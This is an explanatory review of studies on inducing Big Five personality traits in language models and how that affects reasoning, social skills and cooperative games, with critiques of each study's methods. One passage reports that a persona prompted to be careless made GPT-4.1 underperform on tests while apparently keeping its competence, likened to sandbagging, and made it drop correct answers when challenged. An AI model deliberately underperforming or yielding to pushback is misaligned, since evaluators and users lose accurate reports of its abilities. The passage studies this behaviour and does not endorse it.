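For all five traits in Chen and colleagues' results, the version at the socially desirable end did better on average, meaning the end that most people would prefer in themselves or a colleague. Curious, organised, outgoing, kind and calm versions beat incurious, careless, withdrawn, hostile and anxious ones. Social desirability predicts all five gaps without any findings about human intelligence, including the positive gaps for extraversion and agreeableness, which the human findings do not predict.

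One plausible reason for such a rule is that post-training already makes models curious, friendly and calm, so steering them towards the other end pushes them further from the state in which they normally work. Baines and colleagues report that unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 for openness on a scale from −4 to 4, which leaves 2 points of room above it and 6 below. A push towards low openness may therefore move the model much further and do more harm.

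The undesirable versions may also put less work into their answers. Language models usually do better on multi-step problems when they write out the intermediate steps. A model steered towards introversion may write tersely and skip those steps, while one steered towards low openness or low agreeableness may refuse the task or complain about it. Skipping steps could explain why the low-extraversion version did so badly on BBH even though introverted people, who can think at length without speaking, reason as well as extraverts.

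This would be a real effect of the induced trait on performance, so it would support Chen and colleagues' claim that personas change more than style. But it would not be the link found in people, because people don't lose marks on a written test for being quiet. Comparing reply lengths and the numbers of refusals and replies with no usable answer would show how much of the gap comes from this, but Chen and colleagues don't report those figures.

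### Choosing a persona for each question

Chen and colleagues also used their results to build Dynamic Persona Routing, a method meant to match personas to questions. They used 90% of each benchmark to record which steered versions of Llama had solved which questions. For each new question, the program finds the recorded question with the most similar wording and recommends every version that solved that question.

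The method scored 78.7% on MuSR, compared with 54.1% for the best single condition, and 52.3% on GPQA, compared with 42.0%, but the scoring favors the method. It gets credit if any of the recommended versions solves the new question, while the single condition has only one attempt. If three versions each guessed independently on a four-choice question, at least one would be right 58% of the time. A fair comparison would make the program choose one version and count only that answer. The test was also small, with 44 questions for GPQA and 75 for MuSR. On BBH and GSM8K, the method did slightly worse than unsteered Llama despite the generous scoring.

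Damage can't explain one of the GPQA results. Llama's best steered version got 42.0% right, compared with 30.1% for the baseline, and a rise that large across 448 questions is unlikely to be luck, even for the best of ten versions. Chen and colleagues' published table doesn't show which trait produced it. The model might have used its knowledge better, or steering might have changed which answer letter it tends to choose, which could raise the score if the correct letters are unevenly spread. Shuffling the answer options and running the test again would distinguish the two.

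### Predictions that could fail

A stricter experiment would steer traits for which the likeable-end rule and the human findings predict different results. The five broad traits are poorly suited to this, because only openness and neuroticism have dependable links to ability in people, and in both cases the likeable end goes with higher ability. Some narrower facets are better. Anglim and colleagues found that general ability correlates at −.07 with altruism and −.08 with gregariousness, so kind and sociable people score very slightly lower on average. If researchers steered a model towards altruism, the human findings would predict slightly lower scores than for a selfish version, while the likeable-end rule would predict higher scores.

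Weak steering would make the test fairer. If a trait affects reasoning, weak steering in one direction should raise the score above the baseline, and weak steering in the other should lower it. If steering only does damage, both directions should lower the score. Because weak steering may change scores by only a point or two, the experiment would need thousands of questions that the unsteered model gets right about half the time. Of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro come closest to meeting these requirements for the mid-sized models, and GPQA is the least suitable.

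## Do prompting and fine-tuning give the same pattern?

The patterns from prompting and fine-tuning match only in part. With either method, a model made conscientious nearly always scores higher than the same model made careless. The effects of the other four traits change direction with the method, model size or benchmark, and the effect of extraversion does so most often. This inconsistency weakens the case that steering revealed a link between traits and reasoning, because such a link should appear however researchers induce the trait.

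### Training on the way people write

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to train models on how people with a given trait actually write. (They are not the team behind *Quantifying AI Psychology*.) They started with 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known. For each trait, they used posts from the top third of scores as high examples and posts from the bottom third as low examples. They then trained a copy of Llama-3-8B to finish a post in either style from its first five words.

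Facebook posts are short and often fragmentary, so a model trained on them makes a poor conversationalist. Li and colleagues therefore used these small "expert" models to influence Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, while it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The method adds the two models' logits:

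z_combined = z_base + γ · z_expert

Here γ is the weight on the expert's logits, which was set to 0.5. Suppose the large model gives "great" and "fine" a logit of 2 each, and the extraverted expert gives them 3 and 1. The combined logits are 3.5 and 2.5, so the chance of choosing "great" over "fine" rises from 50% to 73%. This method produced 100,000 short dialogues, with ten replies per situation, one for each end of each trait. Real people influenced the style of the dialogues but didn't write them.

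Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on the dialogues, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with preference optimisation, where the rejected reply came from the opposite end of the same trait. They also prompted the original models with a single line such as "You are a person with low extraversion". The test prompts for the fine-tuned models also included a line naming the trait, so the study compares a prompt alone with a prompt plus training.

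The tests covered social reasoning, maths, common sense, general knowledge and whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the larger model's average percentage score across these five areas. With no trait induced, the model scored 54.5.

| Trait | Prompting, high / low | Supervised fine-tuning, high / low | Preference optimisation, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
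| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that conscientious, agreeable, introverted and calm versions reason better, and that this broadly matches findings in people. They see no clear effect of openness. The supervised fine-tuning results fit that description, although the gap for extraversion is only 1.1 points. Judging from the paper's standard errors, chance alone would typically move such a gap by about 0.7 points.

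Only conscientiousness and neuroticism have effects in the same direction under all three methods. The extraverted version does better than the introverted one under prompting, and the effects of openness and agreeableness reverse under preference optimisation.

### One benchmark can decide the sign

The reversal for extraversion comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The prompted extravert solved 80.8% of them and the prompted introvert 33.5%. Without GSM8K, the prompted extravert's average lead of 1.2 points would become a deficit of 3.7, and the introvert would have the higher average under all three methods.

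The introverted model probably hadn't lost half its mathematical ability. On MathQA, a second maths test, it scored 33.3%, slightly better than the extravert's 32.3%. MathQA is multiple choice, while GSM8K requires the model to produce the answer itself, and a character told to be withdrawn might stop early or decline to commit to an answer. The careless and anxious versions also dropped sharply on GSM8K, to 32.6% and 26.0%, but hardly differed from their opposites on MathQA. The comparison isn't decisive, because even the original model scored only 39.0% on MathQA, so its score had less room to fall. Reading the failed GSM8K replies would show whether they contain bad arithmetic or no answer at all.

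The apparent benefit of fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that training improved social, mathematical and commonsense reasoning, and the ten supervised versions averaged 59.6, about five points above the original model. Nearly all of that overall gain comes from CommonsenseQA, where the original model scored 27.0% and the fine-tuned versions averaged about 76%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but a model that gets 74.5% on MMLU must have more everyday knowledge than a near-guessing score suggests. Training probably changed how the model gave its answers more than what it knew.

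### Equally neurotic, unequally good at sums

Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation all raised the larger model's neuroticism score to 5.0 out of 5 on a standard questionnaire, but they reduced its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems by very different amounts. The original model solved 80.6% of the problems, compared with 26.0% under prompting, 76.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 15.2% after preference optimisation. If neuroticism itself lowered accuracy, equally neurotic versions should have lost similar amounts. The questionnaire score is therefore a poor predictor of how much worse the model will do at arithmetic.

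In the smaller model, the anxious versions did better than the calm ones under all three methods, scoring 42.4 against 23.4 under preference optimisation. That training barely separated the two versions on one neuroticism questionnaire, where they scored 3.8 and 3.7, but did separate them on the other, where they scored 3.5 and 1.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the anxious versions' advantage conflicts with the human findings, and suggest that the training may represent neuroticism badly. Their general conclusion about calm models rests on the larger model.

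Supervised fine-tuning also made the small model much worse at arithmetic. It solved 64.7% of the GSM8K problems before training, but nine of its ten fine-tuned versions solved 20.2% or fewer. The training examples were single conversational replies, so the model may have learned to answer immediately instead of working through the steps. The larger model had no comparable drop, and all its supervised versions stayed above 74%.

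### Asking a model to be careless

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) used only prompting, but on five models. The prompts were strings of adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". For low conscientiousness, the model was told to respond as someone extremely lazy, negligent, careless and unsure, among other things. A third, medium setting described someone neither high nor low in the trait. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU and also tested truthfulness, moral judgement, hazardous knowledge and sycophancy.

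The two clearest results concern low conscientiousness and extraversion. All scores are percentages.

| Model | MMLU, no trait prompt | MMLU, low conscientiousness | TruthfulQA, high extraversion | TruthfulQA, low extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 58.9 | 46.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89.0 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
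| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 73.7 | 81.7 |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score by almost 17 points but DeepSeek-V3's by only about one. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models respond more strongly because they are better at playing roles. Their figures don't support this very well, since DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick both started with higher MMLU scores than GPT-4.1 and lost far less.

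They also suggest that a careless persona may lead a model to underperform without losing any competence, which they compare to sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). This fits well with the careless GPT-4.1's score of only 38.7% on everyday moral questions with two possible answers. A model that had lost its competence would still get about half of them right by guessing, so the careless model must often have chosen answers that it would normally reject. When a user challenged its answer, the careless version also abandoned it 98.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% for ordinary GPT-4.1. One might expect this of a character described as extremely unsure.

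The other traits had more specific effects. Low agreeableness lowered the score for everyday moral judgement by 20 to 32 points in every model, but it lowered the MMLU score by more than five points only in Llama-3-8B. High neuroticism lowered the MMLU score by almost 12 points in Llama-3-8B and by less than four in the other four models. The extraverted and introverted versions differed by an average of less than one point on MMLU, but the introverted version did better on TruthfulQA in all five models.

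That last result also holds for both of Li and colleagues' models under all three methods, and it is the most repeatable effect of extraversion in either study. This may be because the wrong answers on TruthfulQA are popular myths, and a lively, talkative character is more likely to repeat a good story. If so, the finding concerns what such a character would say and need not involve any difference in reasoning.

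Several of the prompts come close to dictating the result. The adjectives for high openness include "intelligent" and "analytical", and those for low openness include "unintelligent". When a model told to be extremely unintelligent loses a few points on MMLU, this shows that it can follow an instruction, and the loss shouldn't be attributed to incuriosity. Li and colleagues avoided adjective lists in their main comparison because the words overlap with personality questionnaires, and instead used one-line prompts that name the trait without describing its effects.

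The conscientiousness effect persists when the prompt is worded differently. Fitz and colleagues varied the prompt's tone, the order of the adjectives and the randomness of sampling. In their table of results, the conscientious versions average 86.2% on MMLU and the careless ones 82.2%, though their text gives an example with a much larger gap, 84.6% against 70.0%. The effect arises because the careless versions score below their baselines. Of the 50 high and low versions in the main experiment, only the high-agreeableness version of GPT-4.1 beat its own baseline on MMLU, by 0.1 points.

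### Which method does the least damage?

Handa and colleagues compared fine-tuning, steering and prompting with examples on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured changes in general knowledge, performance on multi-step agent tasks and social bias. Fine-tuning produced the strongest traits but made the models worse at their tasks. Prompting induced the traits well with little loss of ability. Steering was competitive and easy to switch on and off.

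Li and colleagues found almost the reverse with one of the same models, Llama-3-8B. The original model averaged 51.2% on MMLU, compared with about 41% after supervised fine-tuning and about 27% when prompted, which is close to guessing because each question has four options. But when Fitz and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B with a whole paragraph of extreme adjectives, it still averaged about 59%. Li and colleagues' prompt was a single line naming a trait, which is unlikely to do so much more harm than a paragraph, so their low scores probably come from how they ran or scored the test. At this size of model, differences between test set-ups can be larger than any effect of personality.

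Handa and colleagues also found openness uniquely difficult to induce. It overlapped with conscientiousness inside the models, so they developed a technique to separate the two. In a second version of the paper, *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, they add that agreeableness was the trait most resistant to prompting.

Kao and Volkova's *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* helps explain the trouble with openness. The researchers told six models that they had a high or low level of a trait, then gave them a 50-item questionnaire 100 times in each condition. In five of the six models, low openness was harder to produce than a low level of any other trait. Claude 3 Haiku still scored 3.83 out of 5 on openness when told that its openness was low.

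In every model, the item hardest to shift was about ability. GPT-4o Mini, for example, failed to deny that it was quick to understand things in 98 of 100 runs. The models took on a conventional persona without describing themselves as slow. This complicates tests of the link between openness and reasoning. A prompt that leaves out ability may produce only half the trait as questionnaires define it, while one that includes it, like Fitz and colleagues', amounts to an instruction about how well to perform.

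The paper appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025, as do those in the other prompting and fine-tuning studies. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 reacted so differently to the same prompt that these results are a poor guide to how newer models would react.

### The results side by side

The table gives average polarity gaps in points. A plus sign means the version high in the trait did better. The figures for Fitz and colleagues are averages over their five models. The published averages for Li and colleagues' smaller model don't equal a simple mean of the listed benchmarks, but a simple mean gives the same sign in all 15 cases.

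| Study and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, neuron steering | +11.2 | +5.8 | +10.4 | +6.5 | −1.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 70B, prompting | +0.3 | +6.0 | +1.2 | +3.1 | −12.7 |
| Li and colleagues, 70B, supervised fine-tuning | +1.6 | +4.0 | −1.1 | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 70B, preference optimisation | −1.7 | +10.9 | −12.7 | −1.6 | −20.6 |
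| Li and colleagues, 8B, prompting | −4.7 | −2.9 | −5.2 | −3.1 | +2.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B, supervised fine-tuning | +3.2 | +7.2 | −2.5 | +5.1 | +4.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B, preference optimisation | +4.9 | +14.7 | −9.1 | +3.9 | +19.0 |
| Fitz and colleagues, prompting, MMLU | +1.9 | +5.8 | +0.7 | +2.8 | −2.1 |
| Fitz and colleagues, prompting, TruthfulQA | +6.5 | +16.6 | −9.2 | +5.7 | −6.4 |

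Conscientiousness has the most consistent effect on models' scores, with a positive gap in eight of the nine rows, even though in people it has almost no correlation with scores on ability tests. A simple explanation is that a model told or trained to be careless gives careless answers, while a careless person taking an intelligence test usually tries as hard as everyone else.

The rule that models do better at the likeable end of each trait also holds less well here than it did with neuron steering. It works for openness and agreeableness in seven rows out of nine, but fails for extraversion in six rows and for neuroticism in all three of the smaller model's rows. A general advantage for pleasant characters therefore doesn't explain why the outgoing versions did so much better in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

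### Opposite results, both called human-like

Li and colleagues report that introverted models reason better, while Chen and colleagues report that extraverted models do. Both teams describe their results as consistent with psychology. Both findings could be true, since the teams used different methods and mostly different models, but they can't both be evidence that language models resemble people in the same respect.

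Whether an extraverted model outscores an introverted one can depend on the method, even with the same base model and benchmark. Deng and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B's neurons and found that the extraverted version scored 2.2 points higher than the introverted one on GSM8K. In Li and colleagues' tests, the extraverted version scored 5.5 points higher after supervised fine-tuning and 6.7 points higher after preference optimisation, but 17.1 points lower under prompting.

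Both teams could claim a match with human findings because they stated their predictions loosely. Li and colleagues' main text cites research in which extraversion tends to impair thinking, but their summary table lists the human evidence as mixed, with possible benefits for social reasoning and possible harm to focused, solitary work. Chen and colleagues expected extraversion to help with reward-seeking tasks. Either idea may be reasonable for some human task, but both studies used GSM8K and GPQA, so the same maths and science questions would have to count as solitary work in one study and as reward-seeking in the other. In people, the average correlation between extraversion and general ability is about −.01, which supports neither prediction.

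How much a match is worth depends on how easily it could have failed:

strength of evidence = P(match | models resemble people) / P(match | they don't)

Suppose a positive gap for openness is 90% likely if models resemble people and 50% likely if they don't. A positive gap then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which is modest support for a resemblance. If positive and negative gaps for extraversion both count as matches, a match is certain whether or not models resemble people, so the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and the result provides no evidence.

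Flexible predictions also inflate the number of matches. With a firm prediction for each of five traits, chance alone would produce 2.5 matches on average. If two of the predictions fit either sign, that average rises to 3.5, or 70%.

### Fixing the predictions first

Psychologists deal with this problem through preregistration, which means publishing the predictions and the analysis before collecting any data. For experiments on models, a useful preregistration would settle at least the following points:

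- For each trait and benchmark, the researchers would predict a higher score, a lower score or no difference, and cite the human correlation behind the prediction. If a prediction depends on the type of task, they would classify the benchmarks beforehand.
- They would say how large a gap can be and still count as no difference. Otherwise nobody can test the prediction that the human data support for extraversion.
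- They would fix the way of averaging, since including or excluding GSM8K is enough to reverse the sign for extraversion under prompting.
- They would name at least two methods of induction and count a match only if the sign is the same under both.

If a gap within two points of zero counted as human-like on extraversion, for example, the +10.4 from neuron steering and the −12.7 from preference optimisation would both count against a match. Three gaps in the table would fit the human data: the larger Llama model's +1.2 from prompting and −1.1 from supervised fine-tuning, and the five-model average of +0.7 on MMLU. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues presented a result near zero as the human-like one.

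Openness and neuroticism are the two traits with reasonably firm predictions from human research. In the eight rows of the table that don't involve neuron steering, 11 of the 16 results for these traits match the predictions, six for openness and five for neuroticism. If each result had a 50% chance of matching, 11 or more would match about 11% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because several rows come from the same model and the same questions.

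## Do the parallels extend to social reasoning, anxiety and cooperation?

The parallels extend only partly. A model made disagreeable stops cooperating, whereas research on people would predict a far smaller drop in cooperation. Induced traits also change how well a model handles social problems, but often not as they would in people. Upsetting text makes a model describe itself as anxious, but there is no good evidence that this impairs its thinking the way worry is thought to impair people's.

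Social tasks test some traits more fairly than maths and knowledge tests do. If induced agreeableness resembles the human trait, for example, it should have the most effect on tasks that involve other people.

### One feature, many social skills

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) return to the personality features they found with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into more specific parts. They follow the psychologist David Funder in studying the person, the situation and the behaviour together. The "person" is the internal feature for a trait in their 8-billion-weight model. The situations are everyday problems on which a user wants advice, and the behaviours come from SocialEval, a benchmark of social scripts that scores abilities such as teamwork and self-control.

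Steering a single feature usually changed the advice. The model chose the extraverted option 45% of the time without steering, 66% when steered up and 40% when steered down. For neuroticism, the corresponding figures were 21%, 44% and 10%. Steering the openness feature barely changed the advice, with figures of 52%, 54% and 52%.

The team then steered the same features during the social tasks. With conscientiousness at strengths of −1, 0 and +1, the model got 43%, 61% and 63% of the teamwork questions right. The table shows some of the other results as percentages.

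| Trait steered | Ability | Low | Unsteered | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility | 45 | 57 | 62 |
| Conscientiousness | Stress regulation | 47 | 61 | 62 |
| Neuroticism | Pursuing goals | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| Neuroticism | Following rules | 61 | 56 | 46 |
| Neuroticism | Creative skill | 48 | 63 | 72 |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 47 | 50 | 56 |
| Extraversion | Perspective-taking | 49 | 51 | 54 |
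| Extraversion | Pursuing goals | 45 | 39 | 29 |
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeableness | Social warmth | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| Openness | Creative skill | 60 | 63 | 63 |

Steering neuroticism raised many ability scores above the unsteered model's in one direction and lowered them below it in the other. General damage would not produce this pattern, and Chen and colleagues' reasoning scores did not show it. The evidence against general damage is weaker for conscientiousness. Across the 11 abilities listed for it, the high version gained 3.3 points on average and the low version lost 7.4, so most of the difference comes from making the model careless.

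Each table lists only the abilities that Zhang and colleagues call characteristic of that trait, and choosing the clearest shifts makes any pattern look tidier. The five tables name 28 abilities between them, so the conscientiousness table leaves out at least 17.

Some of the scores also rest on very few questions. Every score for organisational skill is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests there were 11 questions. The creative skill scores are consistent with 19 correct answers out of 30 without steering and 21 out of 29 with neuroticism turned up. The teamwork scores are consistent with 44 out of 72 without steering and 43 out of 68 with high conscientiousness. If these counts are right, the model with high conscientiousness scored higher on teamwork despite giving one fewer correct answer, because more of its replies were unusable.

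There is probably a copying error too. Four of the 20 rows for neuroticism, including impulse regulation and persuasive skill, match the rows for extraversion to four decimal places at both strengths. Two different features are unlikely to produce eight identical scores.

The team's January paper, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, reports the same social scores but labels them as strengths of −5 and +5, so these results don't independently confirm it. Both papers define strength by the same formula, so one set of labels is probably wrong. The January text also says extraversion improves teamwork, while the July table shows teamwork falling slightly, from 61% to 57%.

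### Is the pattern human?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains and losses match findings in human personality research. Some of these matches are weak evidence of a parallel, because a conscientious person is responsible, and an irritable person manages anger badly, almost by definition. If steering a model towards conscientiousness improves its answers about responsibility, that shows the steering worked, much as a personality questionnaire would.

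Abilities further from a trait's definition are a more informative test, and on these the match with people is poor. In people, creativity goes with openness, but the openness feature changed the creative score by about one question in 30. The feature may simply have been weak. The neuroticism feature changed the same score by 24 points. Warmth is central to agreeableness, yet turning the agreeableness feature from low to high raised the warmth score by only one point, compared with nine for neuroticism.

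Zhang and colleagues suggest that neuroticism makes the model's associations richer and its language more emotional. But apart from "and", the word that most often activates the neuroticism feature is "feel". A simpler explanation may be that turning up a feature for talk about feelings helps with questions about warmth, whether or not the feature has much to do with neuroticism.

The conscientiousness feature is odder, since full stops account for 86% of its strongest activations. But punctuation alone doesn't explain its activity, because it was active in 347 of 500 sentences about conscientious behaviour and only 31 of 500 about careless behaviour, and the difference remained after another model reworded the sentences. The feature may activate at full stops because the model summarises each sentence there.

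### Working out what someone else knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Agreeable people tend to be somewhat better at it. This finding gives a clearer prediction for language models than most human findings about agreeableness and thinking.

*PHAnToM* (Tan, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether persona prompts affect this ability in GPT-3.5 and four small open models. The prompts described someone with one of the Big Five traits or one of three "dark" traits, such as Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The models then read conversations in which one character missed a part. They had to judge what that character believed, whether the character had access to some information, and whether the character could answer a question about it.

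Tan and colleagues write that agreeableness was associated with better reasoning about other minds, as in people, but their table of results gives little support to this. Across five models and three tasks, the agreeable persona raised nine scores, lowered five and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.3 points. Their text gives a 4.3-point gain for GPT-3.5 on the second task, but the table shows a 4.3-point loss.

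Machiavellianism had much larger effects. It lowered Llama 2's score on the second task by 33.0 points, from 54.6. But it raised three models' scores on the hardest task, which was about beliefs. GPT-3.5's score on that task rose by 6.2 points.

GPT-3.5 scored 9.6% on that task without steering, which is worse than random guessing would score even if each question had ten options. Models of that period often answered as if an absent character knew everything in the conversation, so they reliably picked the wrong option. A persona that only made the answers more random would therefore have raised the score.

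Zhang and colleagues' later work on internal features adds a little evidence. When they turned neuroticism up, perspective-taking fell from 51% to 43%. But their table for agreeableness omits perspective-taking, so it doesn't show whether the two are linked, which is where the human prediction is clearest.

### Anxiety and working memory

Anxiety allows a more precise test because Attentional Control Theory predicts a specific pattern as well as a lower score. If worry takes up working memory, anxiety should make tasks require more effort before it reduces accuracy, and it should do the most harm on demanding tasks.

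Two teams have tried to induce anxiety in models with text. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire used in psychiatry, and it scored as more anxious than people did. They then put anxiety-inducing text before other tasks. In a game of repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards, the model explored more instead of repeating choices that had been rewarded. It also gave more biased answers about social groups.

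Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, had GPT-4 fill in a questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 with no story beforehand and 67.8 after accounts of traumatic events such as accidents and military combat. When a relaxation exercise followed the traumatic account, the average was 44.4.

The second experiment shows that a model's self-report responds to the emotional content of what it has just read. Like any questionnaire given after a prompt, it is circular, because a frightening story makes frightened answers a likely continuation. The first experiment is more informative because it also measured choices. But more exploration and more bias are not the theory's main predictions, and neither experiment tested whether anxiety does more harm when a task requires the model to keep track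 of more.

Does anything in a model resemble occupied working memory? The nearest candidate is probably attention, the step by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. It gives each token i a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose a model is multiplying 47 by 6 and needs the 240 it wrote earlier. If that token scores 6 and 100 other tokens score 0, the 240 gets 80% of the attention weight. Adding 300 tokens of worried text that also score 0 reduces its share to 50%. If the worried text scores 1, because alarming words draw more attention, the share falls to 31%.

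So irrelevant text can compete for a limited resource, much as worry does in the theory. But 300 tokens about gardening would have the same effect as 300 tokens of worry unless they drew less attention. The 240 also stays in the text, where other parts of the model can still use it, whereas a person who forgets the number has to work it out again.

Steering, by contrast, adds no worried text to the input, so any worry that competes for attention must come from what the model writes. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues used mean-difference steering to make their model neurotic. When asked whether to text someone an apology, the model repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than 20 times and never answered. This looks like worry crowding out a task, but models also fall into loops when steering is too strong, and only 14% of replies at this strength were usable.

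Deng and colleagues' milder neuron steering gives no clearer support, since the gap between their neurotic and calm versions of Llama was smaller on arithmetic than on everyday knowledge. If worry were taking up workspace, arithmetic should suffer more because it requires intermediate results. Writing those results down may have protected the model, as it would an anxious person.

A proper test would vary the load. Researchers could give a model problems with two steps or eight, after either anxious text or neutral text of the same length, and compare

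interaction = (neutral − anxious on hard problems) − (neutral − anxious on easy problems)

If anxious text lowered accuracy from 95% to 94% on easy problems and from 70% to 60% on hard ones, the drop would be 9 points larger on the hard problems. The theory predicts this kind of interaction. The researchers should also record how much working the model writes, since anxiety ought to lengthen it before accuracy falls. Repeating the test without written working would show whether the model had been using it as a substitute for memory.

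### Playing the prisoner's dilemma

The clearest parallel is the link between agreeableness and cooperation. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues studied this link using the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026). In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

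The team tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ten-round games against five fixed opponents, with 100 games against each opponent per condition. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two were tit-for-tat, which began by cooperating and then copied the model's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game.

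Sakai and colleagues first gave each of three models a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. All three averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 in people. The researchers then told the models their own scores, and all three cooperated more. If the questionnaire had measured a trait that already governed the models' choices, telling them their scores should have made little difference.

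Next, the team changed one score in the prompt to 1 or 5 and kept the others the same. Agreeableness had the largest effect in every model. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. With agreeableness at 5, the models became more willing to cooperate with opponents who exploited them, but the increase was smaller in the newer models.

People show a tendency in the same direction. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated version of the game in a 2014 experiment by Kagel and McGee. Sakai and colleagues add that agreeable people cooperate more, especially in the early rounds.

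The size of the effect is less humanlike. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, 5 in the first and 1 in each of the others, while steady cooperation earns 30. A selfish player who thought ahead would cooperate until near the end. Without a personality prompt, GPT-5 often did this, defecting only in the last round. With agreeableness set to 1, it was consistently disagreeable and lost most of the available points as a result.

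Another difference is that points are worth nothing to a language model. In 2011 Lönnqvist and colleagues found that personality predicted people's choices when a game had real rewards, with calm and open people cooperating more, but not when the rewards were hypothetical. A language model's games are closer to the hypothetical version.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models were not just matching "agreeable" with "cooperate", because they adjusted to their opponents. That is a fair point about high agreeableness scores, but at the low extreme GPT-4o and GPT-5 didn't adjust at all. Agreeableness and cooperation also overlap in meaning, since the questionnaire includes a question about whether the respondent likes to cooperate.

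Researchers can steer a model's activations instead of naming the trait in the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) did this with a 12-billion-parameter model in the same game. According to Sakai and colleagues, higher agreeableness and conscientiousness increased cooperation but also made the model easier to exploit. The effect of agreeableness is therefore less likely to come only from obeying a prompt.

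### Dividing 40 euros

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) directly compared 17 open models with 4,166 people in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split €40 either equally or €32 to €8, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. The prompts described five levels of a related trait, the dark factor, which is a general tendency to put one's own gain above other people's welfare.

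Fair offers by the models fell from 91% at the lowest level of selfishness to 17% at the highest, while people's fell from 90% to 34%. The models' drop was about a third larger. The prompt for the highest level describes someone who will "ruthlessly pursue" their own interests, so a model that makes an unfair offer is close to following instructions.

The models' behaviour as responders is harder to judge. They accepted the €8 offer 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models failed to reproduce the human pattern, but they describe that pattern inconsistently. In some passages they write that selfish people accept unfair offers more often, and in others that selfish people reject them more often. The models' acceptance rate rose slightly overall, which fits the first description and contradicts the second, so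 the result can't be counted either way without checking how the original human data were coded.

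## Where could a parallel come from without a childhood or a brain?

The parallel most likely comes from human writing. A language model learns from text in which people describe one another's personalities and reveal their own, and post-training then gives the model a default character. Chen and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that models and people handle similar problems in similar ways, but this explanation has the least evidence.

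### How people come by their traits

Psychologists estimate how much genes matter by comparing twins. Identical twins share almost all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. A simple estimate of it is

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If extraversion correlated at .48 in identical twins and .27 in fraternal twins, its heritability would be .42. A 2015 meta-analysis by Vukasović and Bratko found an average heritability of about .40 for personality. Growing up in the same family explains little of the remaining variation, which comes mostly from experiences that siblings don't share and from measurement error.

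Traits also shift with age. Between their twenties and middle age, people on average become more conscientious, more agreeable and calmer.

The brain systems involved are less certain. DeYoung links extraversion and openness to dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps drive exploration and the pursuit of rewards, and calm, steady behaviour to serotonin. Small scanning studies have reported that particular brain regions are larger or smaller in people high in a trait, but studies with more people have mostly failed to confirm this.

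A language model has neither genes nor dopamine. If its traits affect its test scores as people's do, the resemblance must come from its training or from something about solving problems that doesn't depend on biology.

### Text about people and text by people

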